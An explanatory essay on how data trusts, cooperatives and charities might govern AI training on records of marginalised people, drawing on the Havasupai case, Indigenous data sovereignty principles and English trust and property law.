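# Data trusts, data cooperatives and charity-held datasets for training AI on the records of marginalised people

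## Why records used for AI training need a steward

A data steward is an organisation that holds records, or legal rights over them, and decides on other people's behalf how they are used. The word comes from the management of shared resources such as forests and fisheries. *Participatory data stewardship* (2021), a guide from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also uses it to imply that the people affected by the data take part in the decisions. Hospitals, archives and research charities did this work long before the current wave of AI. Developers now want the records to train models, and a trained model keeps working after the records are returned.

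The hardest cases concern marginalised people, meaning groups with less power than others over how records about them are made and what happens to those records afterwards. Hospitals keep diagnoses and prescriptions so that they can treat patients. Helplines keep the text of chats with people in crisis, and social workers write case notes about families who may never read them. Other records come from volunteers, such as the blind people who filmed household objects for the ORBIT collection and the Deaf signers who contributed to ASL Citizen. "The people in the records" means everyone the records describe, whether or not they supplied the material.

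There is a case for training AI on these records. AI systems tend to work less well for disabled people, partly because the training data includes so little about them. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) describes work with three advocacy organisations for people with dwarfism and people with impaired vision. It reports that two disability experts reviewed images an off-the-shelf generator had produced for 662 prompts and found higher defect rates for those two groups. Each organisation then assembled 400 photographs of its members in ordinary settings, with descriptions, for developers to use in training and testing.

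The same photographs could do harm. People have used image generators to invent influencers with Down syndrome and sell sexual content through them, and disabled people have long had their pictures passed around as objects of pity or ridicule. A careful set of 400 images helps a developer who wants respectful pictures, but it probably helps people making sexualised or demeaning ones just as much. Demand for data is also growing. *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026), a summary on the OECD's AI policy site, describes industry warnings of "peak data", a shortage of good human-made text and images at a time when developers want more specialised material. Charities and clinics hold a lot of this specialised material.

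### How training turns records into a model

One example is Foresight, an AI model that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained on National Health Service (NHS) data about 57 million people in England. The NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH compared it to ChatGPT in *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*. Foresight predicts the next event in a medical history, much as ChatGPT predicts the next word in a sentence.

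To train a model on patient records, a developer usually starts with a network of weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, which may be random or come from an earlier model. Software turns each patient's history into a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and admissions. The model takes in the first part of the sequence and outputs a probability for each event that might come next. The software then computes an error, normally the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the event that actually came next. The error is 2.3 if that probability was 10% and 0.7 if it was 50%. For every weight, the software works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. The software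 repeats this millions of times, working through the events in every patient's history.

During training, each patient's record slightly adjusts the model's weights, but it isn't stored there like a row in a table. The weights mostly retain general patterns, such as which illnesses tend to follow which, though some rare or repeated passages can survive almost word for word. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of English medical records, objects to very large models, arguing that they embed patient data "in a way no one can check".

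Developers can train a model on the records of far fewer than 57 million patients. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) lists earlier models of health records trained on data from as few as 1.6 million people and as many as 55 million. Developers can also start from an existing model. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes adapting OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download. The developers gave it patients' earlier hospital notes and used the later notes as the answers. They trained only a small add-on, known as a LoRA adapter, which costs far less than retraining the whole model. The result slightly outperformed OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5 on the same benchmark. An organisation with a store of notes and a modest budget can now do something similar, and so can anyone it gives the notes to.

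Training a model on records is harder to undo than lending them for a study. Suppose a charity lends a university a copy of its case notes. When the study ends, the university deletes its copy, and only what the researchers published remains outside the charity. If the university has trained a model on the notes, however, deleting them doesn't change the model's weights. The university can easily copy the weights, sell them or post them online, where other people can train them further on other data. A downstream model is any model trained or fine-tuned on the steward's records, or any later model built from one. The charity may never hear of most of these models.

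Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026), in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, find that projects run by artists have working rules for where files are stored and on what terms they move, but not for the learning layer, where someone trains a model and someone gains control of it. Members of the TRANSFER Data Trust, an artists' cooperative, can withdraw their work from its archive, but there is no equivalent way to remove it from a model trained on it. Fifteen British choirs recorded a training set for an exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London, with a data steward and legal advisers available. They agreed to the training, but they do not decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it now that the exhibition has closed.

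A steward's control over a model depends on where its weights are kept. Researchers can train a model inside a secure data environment, a controlled computer system where approved users analyse records without taking them away, and the steward can then refuse to release the model. medConfidential wants this to be the rule for NHS data, with researchers taking out only their findings. Once the weights have left the environment, the steward has to rely on contracts and tests of the model, both of which have limits.

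### De-identified does not mean anonymous

Holders of records often answer such worries by saying that they have removed the names. Records without direct identifiers such as names and addresses are de-identified, but they are anonymous only if nobody could reasonably work out who is who. European and UK data protection rules cover de-identified records for as long as people can still be recognised in them, but do not cover anonymous records. The developers of Foresight described their data as de-identified. medConfidential replies that the data are still personal data, and says that the developers and the UK data regulator agree.

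We have known for decades that a few ordinary facts can identify a person. By one well-known estimate, zip code, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of the US population. Free text used to be safer because somebody had to read it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have removed that protection. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose real identities they knew, summarised each user's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of one to four dollars a person. The researchers point out that these users were easy targets because they had linked their own LinkedIn pages and were not trying to hide.

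Their second test used text more like a helpline transcript. The agent tried to identify the people in 33 of 125 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had redacted before publishing. As far as the researchers could establish by hand, it identified nine correctly and two incorrectly. The rate for helpline chats might well be lower, because few people who ring a helpline leave as wide a public trail as a working scientist. But a chat or a case note mentions towns, jobs, illnesses and relatives in much the same way, and the person most likely to look may be a former partner who already knows many of the details. A steward should therefore treat de-identified text as text about recognisable people.

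### Why individual consent protects poorly

The usual safeguard is to ask each person for consent. Stewards should still do this, but individual consent leaves large gaps.

One gap is that records collected for one purpose can be used for another. *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (Digital Health, 2025) reports that NHS England paused Foresight in June 2025 after a joint committee of two doctors' bodies said nobody had told it that the model was being trained on family doctors' data, which the NHS had collected for COVID-19 research. Family doctors are the data controllers for those records, which in European and UK law means they decide why and how personal data are used. The Royal College of GPs said its members wanted to be sure that no one was using the data beyond their scope (RCGP, 2025). If the doctors' representatives did not know, it is hard to see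 how a patient could have agreed or refused.

One person's record also has consequences for other people. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen built a theory of data law on this point in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). Viljoen distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and whoever collects their data from the horizontal relation between that person and everyone who shares some relevant feature with them. Existing law, with its notices, contracts and rights of access, is mostly about the vertical relation.

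Viljoen's main example is a tattoo. Police photograph the tattoo of a prisoner, Adam, and a company uses the picture to train software that recognises gang tattoos. Police later use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. A stronger right for Adam would probably have protected Ben as well, because Adam would have refused to let the company use the photograph. In a second version, Adam regrets his years in a gang and willingly posts the photograph on a website for tattoo enthusiasts, labelling it as a gang sign in the hope that it will help to identify other members. The company buys the website. Adam has consented to the use and even approves of it, so strengthening his rights would not protect Ben, who is in the same position as before.

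Viljoen argues that companies value one person's data largely because it lets them predict and influence other people. The people whose records train a model can therefore be different from the people it is used on, and no one asks the second group for consent. Records of marginalised people contain many such links between people. Genetic data reveal information about relatives. When a caller lets a helpline train a model on their chat, that chat also affects how the model processes the chats of later callers, who may be less willing to agree.

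The third gap is bargaining power. A single record has almost no value to a developer who has millions, so one person's refusal barely affects the developer and gives that person no leverage. Most people also lack the time and expertise to find out who holds their data, let alone negotiate. Viljoen concludes that stronger individual rights cannot solve the problem and that decisions about data need collective, democratic institutions.

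### The case for pooling rights

Two years earlier, *Bottom-up data Trusts*, by the lawyer Delacroix and the computer scientist Lawrence, had proposed one such institution. It started from the rights that people in Europe already have under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to see the data that an organisation holds on them, to move some of it elsewhere, and in some circumstances to have it erased. Hardly anyone uses these rights, and some large organisations told researchers that they had never received a request for access. The paper proposed that people pool their rights and hand them to an independent trustee, who would exercise them for everybody and have some bargaining power when negotiating with companies and hospitals.

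The trustee would owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with undivided loyalty to someone else's interests, which is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Trustees may draw a fee but may not otherwise profit from the trust, and in a dispute they must show that they served the beneficiaries. Delacroix and Lawrence reject the American law professor Jack Balkin's proposal to impose fiduciary duties on the companies that collect data, because a company cannot be wholly loyal to its users while making as much as it can from their data for its shareholders.

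They also wanted many trusts. One might share health data freely for research, another might share it only for payment, and a third might take as few risks as possible. People would join the one that suited them and leave if it no longer did. For this to work, new trusts must be easy to set up, data must be secure, and people must be able to move their data and have it erased. The last two conditions are not assured. The GDPR right to erasure has large exceptions, and as Choksi and colleagues note, the law does not yet let people transfer such rights to a trustee. Whether trust law can accommodate data at all is also disputed.

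AI training itself creates two further difficulties. First, a trustee's bargaining power comes from the threat to erase members' data, but once a developer has trained a model, withdrawing the data affects only later versions, and the current one keeps running. Second, as Viljoen points out, a trustee who is perfectly loyal to the trust's members may still neglect the interests of people outside it. Delacroix and Lawrence partly allow for this by saying that public rules must limit what trusts can choose. The Ada Lovelace Institute goes further and counts as beneficiaries everyone whom the use of the data may affect, including people missing from the data. Small groups, such as people with a rare condition, may also have no competing trusts to choose from and will be lucky to have one good steward.

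### Forms of steward and the decisions they face

Stewards come in three main forms, and real ones often mix them.

A data trust is a steward whose trustees owe duties of loyalty to named beneficiaries. Strictly, the term means a trust under trust law, but many organisations use it loosely, including the artists' cooperative TRANSFER.

A data cooperative is a steward owned and governed by members who pool their data. Members vote on who gets access and how to share any proceeds. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, likens data cooperatives to credit unions.

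A charity-held dataset consists of records that a charity or non-profit holds and must use for its public purposes. The people in the records need not be members or named beneficiaries. This makes the form practical for existing records but leaves those people with less direct power.

None of the three has a long record with AI. Field Reid and Modhvadia (2024), in *Participatory and inclusive data stewardship*, reviewed the field for the Ada Lovelace Institute and found no settled definition of stewardship, no mature models to copy and too little evaluation to say what works. Anyone who sets up a steward is therefore still partly experimenting. The decisions are clear enough, and the first five fall before training, while the steward can still refuse:

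1. Who may speak for the people in the records?
2. Should the steward be a trust, a cooperative, a charity or some mixture?
3. What must people agree to before anyone trains a model on their records, and what should happen with old records whose subjects nobody can reach?
4. What may the developer do with the trained model and with downstream models?
5. Who may use the records, and on whose computers?
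6. How will the steward check finished models against the terms?
7. What can it offer someone who withdraws after training?
8. Who pays for the work, and what comes back to the people in the records?

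## Deciding who may speak for the people in the records

When a developer asks to train a model on a set of records, someone needs the authority to answer on behalf of the people in them. Each person can keep that authority over their own records. It can also belong to a political body that already governs them, such as a tribal council, or to an advocacy organisation. Or the steward can set up a new board and either appoint its members or have the people in the records elect them.

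Letting each person speak for themselves allows for disagreement. A patient who wants a model trained on her scans can agree while her neighbour refuses, and neither has to accept a leader they did not choose. But one person's record affects other people, as Viljoen's tattoo example shows, and one person alone has almost no bargaining power.

Most marginalised groups have no equivalent of a tribal council, whose mandate doesn't depend on the data project. A council also deals with land, schools and health, can negotiate as a government, and will still exist when the project's grant runs out.

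Advocacy organisations often know the subject best and can decide quickly. In each of the three disability organisations that Choksi and colleagues worked with, one project lead made all the final decisions about the dataset's structure and content. Two of the three leads belonged to the disability community they represented. But many disabled people never join an organisation, and those who do may join for the social events.

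A new board can be designed for this role, with seats reserved for the people in the records and a rule barring developers from membership. But it starts without a mandate, and whoever writes its rules usually picks its first members.

A steward can combine these. The safest combination probably gives both the group and the individual a veto, so the group decides whether anyone may use its records, and each member can still keep their own out. The Havasupai case in Arizona shows why individual consent is not enough.

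### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 one of them asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had studied the tribe since 1963, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her the Havasupai would probably not be interested, but almost immediately she applied for a grant to study it among them, and got it. This account comes from the Arizona Court of Appeals' 2008 decision in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents*. The judges relied mostly on an outside lawyer's investigation and, because there had been no trial, read the facts in the plaintiffs' favour.

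In May 1990 the tribal council authorised research into diabetes, according to *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*. The researchers then drew blood from more than 200 people by the court's count, or about 400 according to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* (AI/AN means American Indian and Alaska Native). Their consent form was much broader than the council's permission, covering research into "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". The two articles disagree about whether everyone signed it, but they agree that the donors believed their blood was for diabetes research.

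In November 1991 Markow reported that the Havasupai varied too little genetically for genes to explain who had diabetes. Researchers at ASU and elsewhere kept using the blood, for at least four doctoral dissertations and various papers. Some of this work dealt with schizophrenia and inbreeding, and some with ancient migrations from Asia, which contradict the Havasupai belief that they originated in the Grand Canyon. In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, asked at a student's dissertation defence how the researchers had obtained the donors' permission. The student did not answer clearly. Two months later the tribe banished ASU's professors and employees from the reservation.

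The tribe sued, and so did Tilousi and 51 other members. A federal judge dismissed the individuals' claims alleging lack of informed consent and breach of fiduciary duty (Chicago-Kent College of Law, *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe*, 2009). The court also dismissed the claims the tribe had brought on its members' behalf, but let the tribe plead some of its own. Arizona's appeals court revived both cases in 2008 on a procedural point about how the plaintiffs had notified the state of their demands.

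In April 2010 the two sides settled. The Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced that the regents had apologised and would return the blood. The regents also offered scholarships and help in seeking money for a clinic and a high school. The regents paid 41 plaintiffs a total of $700,000, or about $17,000 each if split equally. The tribe had asked for $50 million. No court decided whether the later studies went beyond what the donors had agreed to.

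Much of the harm fell on the tribe as a whole. The legal scholar Katherine Drabiak-Syed, in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, wants researchers to count group, cultural and dignitary harms among a study's risks. A paper on inbreeding among the Havasupai reflects on every member, including those who never gave blood. The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* explained that the origin account also matters politically, because the tribe's claim to be guardian of the canyon rests on it. The individuals' lawyers wrote that many of their clients had become afraid to visit the health clinic.

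Removing the donors' names from the samples would have prevented little of this, because the researchers kept the tribe's name. US rules on human research did not cover samples without personal identifiers, yet a group label on a collection is enough to cause stigma, according to *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data*. Similarly, if clinic notes mention a community alongside its diagnoses, a model trained on them may repeat that association to every later user.

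### Indigenous data sovereignty

Indigenous peoples had begun to claim authority over such data well before the Havasupai settlement. This claim, known as Indigenous data sovereignty, covers data about their people, lands and knowledge. Those who make it regard governing this data as a right they already have as peoples, which governments and universities can respect or violate but do not grant.

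In Canada, First Nations developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998 in response to research that disregarded their rights and interests. The First Nations Information Governance Centre (2022) has looked after the principles since 2010 on behalf of all First Nations, which own them collectively. Ownership means a community owns its information as a group, much as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of research, from the first question to the final report. Access is the right to see information about the community, whoever holds it, and possession means the community physically holds the information.

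Possession helps a First Nation enforce the other three OCAP principles of ownership, control and access. A First Nation that keeps records on its own servers can make researchers come to it and can turn them away. A developer who leaves with the model weights escapes this control, so a First Nation that wants to apply OCAP to AI needs to ask for possession of the weights as well.

The CARE principles are broader. Indigenous data specialists drafted them at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018, according to ELOKA, an Arctic data service. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published them the next year to complement the FAIR principles, which ask scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR concerns how well data travel. CARE concerns who gains from them and who decides:

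- Collective benefit: data systems should work in ways that let Indigenous peoples benefit from the data.
- Authority to control: others must recognise Indigenous peoples' rights in the data and support their authority over them.
- Responsibility: those who use the data should build good relationships and strengthen the community's own skills, languages and ways of seeing the world.
- Ethics: users should minimise harm, pursue justice and consider future uses.

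A steward needs to do more than adopt the CARE principles for Indigenous data. The subtitle of the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) gives priority to Indigenous peoples' own community standards, and these differ. The US government recognises 575 tribes, and Traci Morris of the Tribal Nations Policy Institute told investors at a panel that there can be as many approaches to AI. The Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* describes the panel. One value Morris reported is treating data as kin, so that a tribe asks how it would care for a relative.

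Many Māori regard data as a taonga (treasured thing) and hold that data about a person also belong to that person's whānau (extended family), hapū (subtribe) and iwi (tribe). On this view, a patient can't sign away her genome or her grandmother's stories on her own.

### What this requires before training

The New Zealand government's *Māori Data and AI*, published on data.govt.nz, turns some of this into advice for businesses. It defines Māori data as digital or digitisable information about or from Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments. A company following the advice would start by finding out which Māori data it holds and why it needs them. It would involve Māori in decisions early, ask them which items are tapu (sacred or restricted), and agree on purposes and conditions before seeking informed consent. It would avoid training AI on the data without explicit permission,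 and plan how to stop using a tool that caused problems.

The guidance is brief and introductory, and officials intend to replace it with something more detailed. It has two large gaps. A company can drop a tool without removing anything from the model's weights, and it can follow all the advice and still not know whom to ask for permission. A hospital's patients may come from dozens of iwi, none of which can give permission for the others. Permission is simpler when one community made the material. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, controls its recordings through its own licence.

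Some Indigenous researchers want authority to begin even earlier, with the research question. The geneticist Krystal Tsosie, who is Diné (Navajo) and works at Arizona State University, told a meeting in Montréal that companies use data from Indigenous communities and then sell products those communities can't afford. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* that Tsosie wants research designed to benefit the community, with its members setting the questions and its data and samples staying on ancestral lands.

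The Tucson Indian Center in Arizona has provided health care, job training and emergency housing help to Native people in the city since 1963. *Governing Our Data on Our Own Terms* (Baysa, Lopez and Fred, November 2026) reports that for years the center designed nearly all its data collection, from intake forms to satisfaction surveys, to answer other people's questions. A model trained on those forms would learn the categories that outsiders had asked for. Dylan Baysa, of the center, has pointed out that Native communities may define health differently from the general population.

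In 2023 the center and the US arm of the charity Partners In Health launched a coalition to oversee a Native-led and Native-owned data system, with an advisory council to uphold Indigenous data sovereignty. Partners In Health's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2024) lists the aims as better services, policy and public funding. Agreeing to those aims would not mean giving permission to train a commercial model.

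The center also raises the question of who counts as a representative. More than 70% of American Indians and Alaska Natives live in urban areas, partly because federal policy in the 1950s pushed people off reservations. A city clinic may see members of many nations, whose governments may be hundreds of miles away. The center knows these people well, but it is a service provider, not their government. It would make sense for such an organisation to consult the tribal governments concerned, as well as its own council, on a decision as lasting as AI training.

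### Groups with no recognised body

Homeless people, care leavers (adults who spent part of their childhood in state care) and helpline callers have no council to consult, and deciding who may speak for them raises a different problem for each group.

Homelessness is often temporary, so a shelter's old case notes describe many people who now have homes and may not want to be reminded of that time. A panel of current residents would know what the service is like but would not represent everyone in the files. The shelter should probably include former residents on the panel too.

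Care leavers are easier to find, and some run their own organisations. But the public authority that holds their files was once responsible for raising them, and may have failed them. Because it has an interest in how people read those files, it should not choose who speaks for the people in them.

Helplines promise confidentiality, so they often can't contact former callers to ask them to elect representatives. The records also contain people with opposing interests. A caller might describe a violent partner, a child and a sister, which puts all four in the records, and nobody can represent both the caller and the violent partner. A steward should admit this, say that it acts for callers, and protect the others through privacy rules that don't depend on anyone speaking for them. Future callers also need representation, because they will lose the service if people stop trusting it.

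In cases like these a steward has to build a substitute. It could recruit a paid panel by lottery from current and former service users, give seats to groups run by service users, and publish a list of those it failed to reach. The panel should have the power to stop a project. Approving one on behalf of thousands of strangers is a much greater power, and a panel of twelve has a weak claim to it.

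An organisation can also earn trust by how it handles records over time. The Sovereign Bodies Institute, an Indigenous-led non-profit, holds data on missing and murdered Indigenous relatives. Advocates and investigators who want access must email the institute, explaining which data they need and how they plan to use them, according to *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026). It gives access only to those who can show that they will handle the data responsibly and in line with Indigenous values. Families never voted for the institute, but they can judge it by its decisions about access.

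### How representatives get captured

Once a body controls access to valuable records, other people have reason to influence it. In *African data trusts* (2022), Olorunju and Adams examine whether data trusts would work in Africa and find serious problems with importing models from elsewhere. Trusts may reinforce existing imbalances of power, and Research ICT Africa's *Data trusts to support participatory data governance in South Africa?* (2022) explains how this could happen.

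A trust protects its beneficiaries because they can take a disloyal trustee to court. But at least 16 million South Africans, over a quarter of the population, live under customary legal systems and settle disputes through traditional community processes. Many distrust the formal courts and don't know what rights they have over data, so a trustee could hand their records to an exploitative company at little risk. If lawmakers had exempted the trust from strict consent rules to make sharing easier, the company could get the records more easily than before. Colonial governments also claimed to act as trustees for African land and people. The institute warns that data trusts could end up serving "an elite few".

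Handing authority to traditional leaders would not necessarily solve this, since many customary structures are patriarchal. The institute would like new communities to form around data, for example to advance women's rights in one area. It compares data trusts with stokvels, the savings clubs in which more than 11 million South Africans pool money and take turns to draw on it. However, stokvel members soon notice if money goes missing, whereas people in a data trust may never learn that someone has copied their records.

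Olorunju and Adams still think that trusts built on African values and collective decision-making could help to correct old imbalances, and they recommend investing in women's empowerment and in skills. The warning also applies outside South Africa, because helpline callers and homeless people know little about what happens to their data and few could afford to sue.

Governments can appoint themselves as representatives too. A draft South African policy on data and cloud services would have made the state trustee of all government data generated in the country. After heavy criticism, the government withdrew the draft for more consultation.

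Funding terms can limit a representative's choices even when everyone means well. An international charity recruited the three disability organisations in the study by Choksi and colleagues. Each signed a contract under which it would be paid for its time and was asked to publish its finished image set as open source. The project leads later considered the licence terms carefully, but the contract had already largely settled whether to release the images at all. A steward can reduce this risk by paying representatives before they decide, and the same amount whatever they decide.

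### Refusing training altogether

A representative who can negotiate terms but can't refuse outright has little power. Training is hard to undo, so uncertainty about the facts is a reason to wait. A community that refuses this year can agree next year, when it may know more or have found a better partner, but once it agrees, it can't take back the weights of a model trained on its records.

Perry and colleagues point out that, under the GDPR, a community could agree to training and still have no meaningful control over the trained model if nobody could identify personal data in it. If the developer won't share decisions about the model, refusing may be the only real decision the community can make.

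Some people object to the whole arrangement. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports technologist Amber Craig's view that large companies will take Māori data offshore and then sell Māori their own knowledge back. Craig compares this with the surveying and taking of Māori land. People at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, are considering how to bring back data that others have taken and host it on their own land. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which works on a family of Indigenous languages in North America, forbids data mining. According to *IKTRACE* (2026), it once demanded that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data.

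Refusal has drawbacks. AI tools may go on working badly for the group, as they do for many disabled people, and a developer may find worse data elsewhere. Tsosie argues that Indigenous communities' data are already on the way into these systems, and that the question is whether the communities govern what the data become. A leader's refusal also binds members who would have agreed, such as a parent hoping for a better diagnostic tool. Leaders can also refuse for bad reasons. A charity might block a study of its case notes because the notes would show how badly it had treated people.

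A mistaken refusal can do harm, but people can usually recover from it more easily than from a mistaken permission. A steward should therefore ask for a stronger mandate to permit a use of the records than to refuse it. For example, a small panel could refuse on its own, but permission would need both the panel's agreement and a wider vote or consultation.

### Checking a mandate

Before relying on someone who claims to speak for the people in the records, a steward or a developer should ask for answers it can check:

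1. Who chose this representative, and how can those people remove them? "The funder" and "nobody" are both common answers.
2. Which of the people in the records does the mandate cover? A membership list helps, compared with the number of people the records describe.
3. Does it cover AI training? The Havasupai council had approved diabetes research, and the researchers needed to go back to it.
4. Who pays the representative, and what would they lose by refusing?
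5. Have they ever turned down a request or changed a decision after members objected?
6. Who gave them technical and legal advice, and did the developer choose the adviser?
7. Where can someone who disagrees complain without hiring a lawyer, and can that person keep their own record out?
8. Who takes over if the organisation closes? The model may still be in use by then.

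## Holding data in a legal trust

A representative with a good mandate can still make a bad or self-serving deal. The people in the records need some way to require whoever decides for them to act in their interests, and the trust is an old device in English law for doing this.

### How a trust works

A trust usually begins when one person, the settlor, transfers something valuable to another, the trustee, to manage for the benefit of a third, the beneficiary. Trustees legally own the trust property. They can sell it, lend it or sue over it, but they must use those powers for the beneficiaries. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) traces the idea to landowners who left England for the Crusades and put caretakers in charge of their estates. When some of them returned, their caretakers disputed who owned the land. The Courts of Chancery sided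 with the returning owners, and judges developed the law of trusts from there.

A settlor has to make clear that they intend to create a trust, what property it covers and who the beneficiaries are. A description such as "patients of this clinic since 2010" can be enough to identify the beneficiaries.

If a beneficiary who suspects a trustee of disloyalty goes to court, the trustee has to show that he acted properly, and the court can replace him and make him hand over whatever he gained. Someone suing over an ordinary contract generally has to prove the breach and her own loss. A patient whose scan helped train a commercial model would struggle to show that she had lost any money, so she would be much better off as a beneficiary.

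### Why lawyers doubt that data can be trust property

A trust must hold property, and English judges have long refused to treat information as property. *The Basics Of Private And Public Data Trusts* (Lau, Penner and Wong, 2019) quotes Lord Upjohn's opinion in *Boardman v Phipps* (1967), a case about knowledge gained while acting for a trust. He wrote that information "is not property at all", although courts will stop people from passing on what they learned in confidence.

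The best-known illustration is *Oxford v Moss*, reported in 1979. A student at Liverpool University got hold of the proof of an examination paper, meaning to read it and put it back. That made it hard to accuse him of stealing the paper, so prosecutors accused him of stealing the information on it. The court held that confidential information was not property that anyone could steal under the Theft Act 1968.

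The Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to a database in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014). Your Response managed subscriber data for Datateam, a magazine publisher, and refused to give access to the files until Datateam paid what it owed. It claimed the same right that a garage has to keep a car until the owner pays for repairs. The court rejected this because a database is not a tangible thing that anyone can possess. The contract determined who could have the files, and Your Response had broken it. The judges saw a powerful case for changing the law but left that to Parliament, according to Mondaq's *Intangible property, such as electronic databases, may not be subject to liens*.

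### The Digital Assets Act of 2025

Parliament did change the law of property eleven years later, though with cryptocurrency in mind. English law had traditionally divided personal property into things people can physically possess, such as gold, and things they can only claim through the courts, such as a debt. The Law Commission's *Digital assets as personal property* (2024) explains that crypto-tokens fit neither category, because nobody can physically hold a token, yet tokens would still exist if every court ignored them. Some lawyers relied on an 1885 judgment to argue that there was no third category.

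Since 2 December 2025, the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* has prevented courts in England, Wales and Northern Ireland from denying that something is property merely because it falls outside the two traditional categories, things in possession and things in action.

This probably does nothing for a steward holding case notes, because information fails to qualify as property for another reason. Out-Law's *Law Commission clarifies new digital asset property law intentions* explains the reasoning of the Commission, the official body that proposed the Act. Property has to be "rivalrous", meaning that one person's use interferes with another's. Two people can't spend the same token, but any number of developers can train models on the same case notes. The Commission expects ordinary digital files and records to fail this test in most cases. Parallel Parliament's *All 6 contributions to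 the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* records the minister responsible, Lord Ponsonby, telling peers that someone who sends a Word document still has the original. He also said that the Bill would not help families to reach a dead relative's digital photos, which are not personal property.

Model weights can also be copied exactly, so the same reasoning probably applies to them. If so, trustees could not follow a leaked model from one holder to the next as they could a stolen painting. The Act leaves the limits of the new category to the courts, as the Law Commission noted when the Act became law. A judge might one day extend the category to an unusual dataset, but a steward would be unwise to rely on that.

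### The three pilots of 2019

The term "data trust" spread in Britain after a 2017 government-commissioned review of AI, which wanted organisations to share more data and used the words loosely. Its two writers specified that they did not mean a legal entity. In January 2019 the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, began testing the idea with the government in three pilots:

- In the wildlife pilot, the ODI worked with the conservation network WILDLABS on sharing video and audio from wild places and border controls, in the long run to reduce illegal trade in animals.
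- In the food waste pilot, it worked with the non-profit WRAP on whether shared data could help to reduce waste.
- In Greenwich, the London borough and the Greater London Authority looked at data on energy consumption, parking spaces and charging bays for electric vehicles.

The pilots ran for about three months, until 31 March. Lawyers from Queen Mary University of London, BPE Solicitors and Pinsent Masons then wrote up the legal lessons and concluded that "trust law is not an appropriate legal structure for data trusts", giving three main reasons. The first was the doubt about property. The second was that trustees of an ordinary trust must think only of their beneficiaries, so they could not allow a use that served the wider public but did nothing for the beneficiaries. The third was that trustees may not profit from a trust unless its terms allow it, which would put off companies that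 hoped to gain from sharing their data.

Out-Law reported that the ODI agreed trust law was "inappropriate" and asked for more work on corporate structures. The lawyers' main alternatives were a contract signed by everyone involved, or a separate body, such as a company or partnership, to manage the data and access to it. SCL's *Introducing Data Trusts* (2019) describes the corporate option as broader and more flexible. Representatives of the various interests could sit on its board. But Mills & Reeve's *Structure of a data trust* warns that company directors must act in the company's interests, and may have to put those ahead of the public's. The lawyers also imagined a public regulator for data trusts, but no such regulator existed.

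Pinsent Masons (2019) said the pilots showed that each data trust needed its own structure and rules, and I see no reason to doubt that.

 

But the ODI had asked the lawyers how organisations could share data with one another, and none of the pilots dealt with diagnoses, case notes or calls for help. A helpline caller would probably welcome a trustee who must act only for the callers and may not profit from them, yet both requirements are among the features that the lawyers counted against trust law.

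They also set aside the charitable trust, because they think charity law would make it suitable for only a minority of data trusts. A trust for the records of a helpline or hospital might well belong to that minority. Lau and colleagues reply that useful research counts as a charitable purpose if the findings reach the public, even if some readers then make money from them. But a charitable trust serves a purpose and has no beneficiaries who can sue, so the people in the records could not enforce it in court. The Attorney General or a regulator such as the Charity Commission would have to do so. On the profit objection, Lau and colleagues reply that a trustee can also be one of the beneficiaries, and that a trust may pay its trustees.

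### Rights over data as trust property

The objection about property can also be answered, because trustees hold rights, not data. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Data Trusts and Defining Property*, the lawyer Ben McFarlane gives the example of a bank account. A solicitor who keeps clients' money in an account owns no particular notes or coins, only a right to be paid by the bank, and holds that right on trust for the clients. *Oxford v Moss* was about theft and *Your Response* was about unpaid bills, and a court that refuses to treat something as property in such cases may still accept that it can be held on trust.

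A helpline could keep its transcripts on its own computers and sign a contract with three trustees, promising that nobody will train a model on them without the trustees' approval. The trustees would hold that contractual right on trust for the callers, so nobody has to own the information. If the helpline gave the transcripts to a developer without approval, the trustees could sue the helpline, and if they did nothing, the callers could sue the trustees. Trustees could also hold the drive that stores the files, and any copyright in the files. The courts are fairly flexible about what else can be held on trust. In a case involving the boxing promoter Don King, the Court of Appeal accepted a trust over contracts that the parties could not transfer to anyone else.

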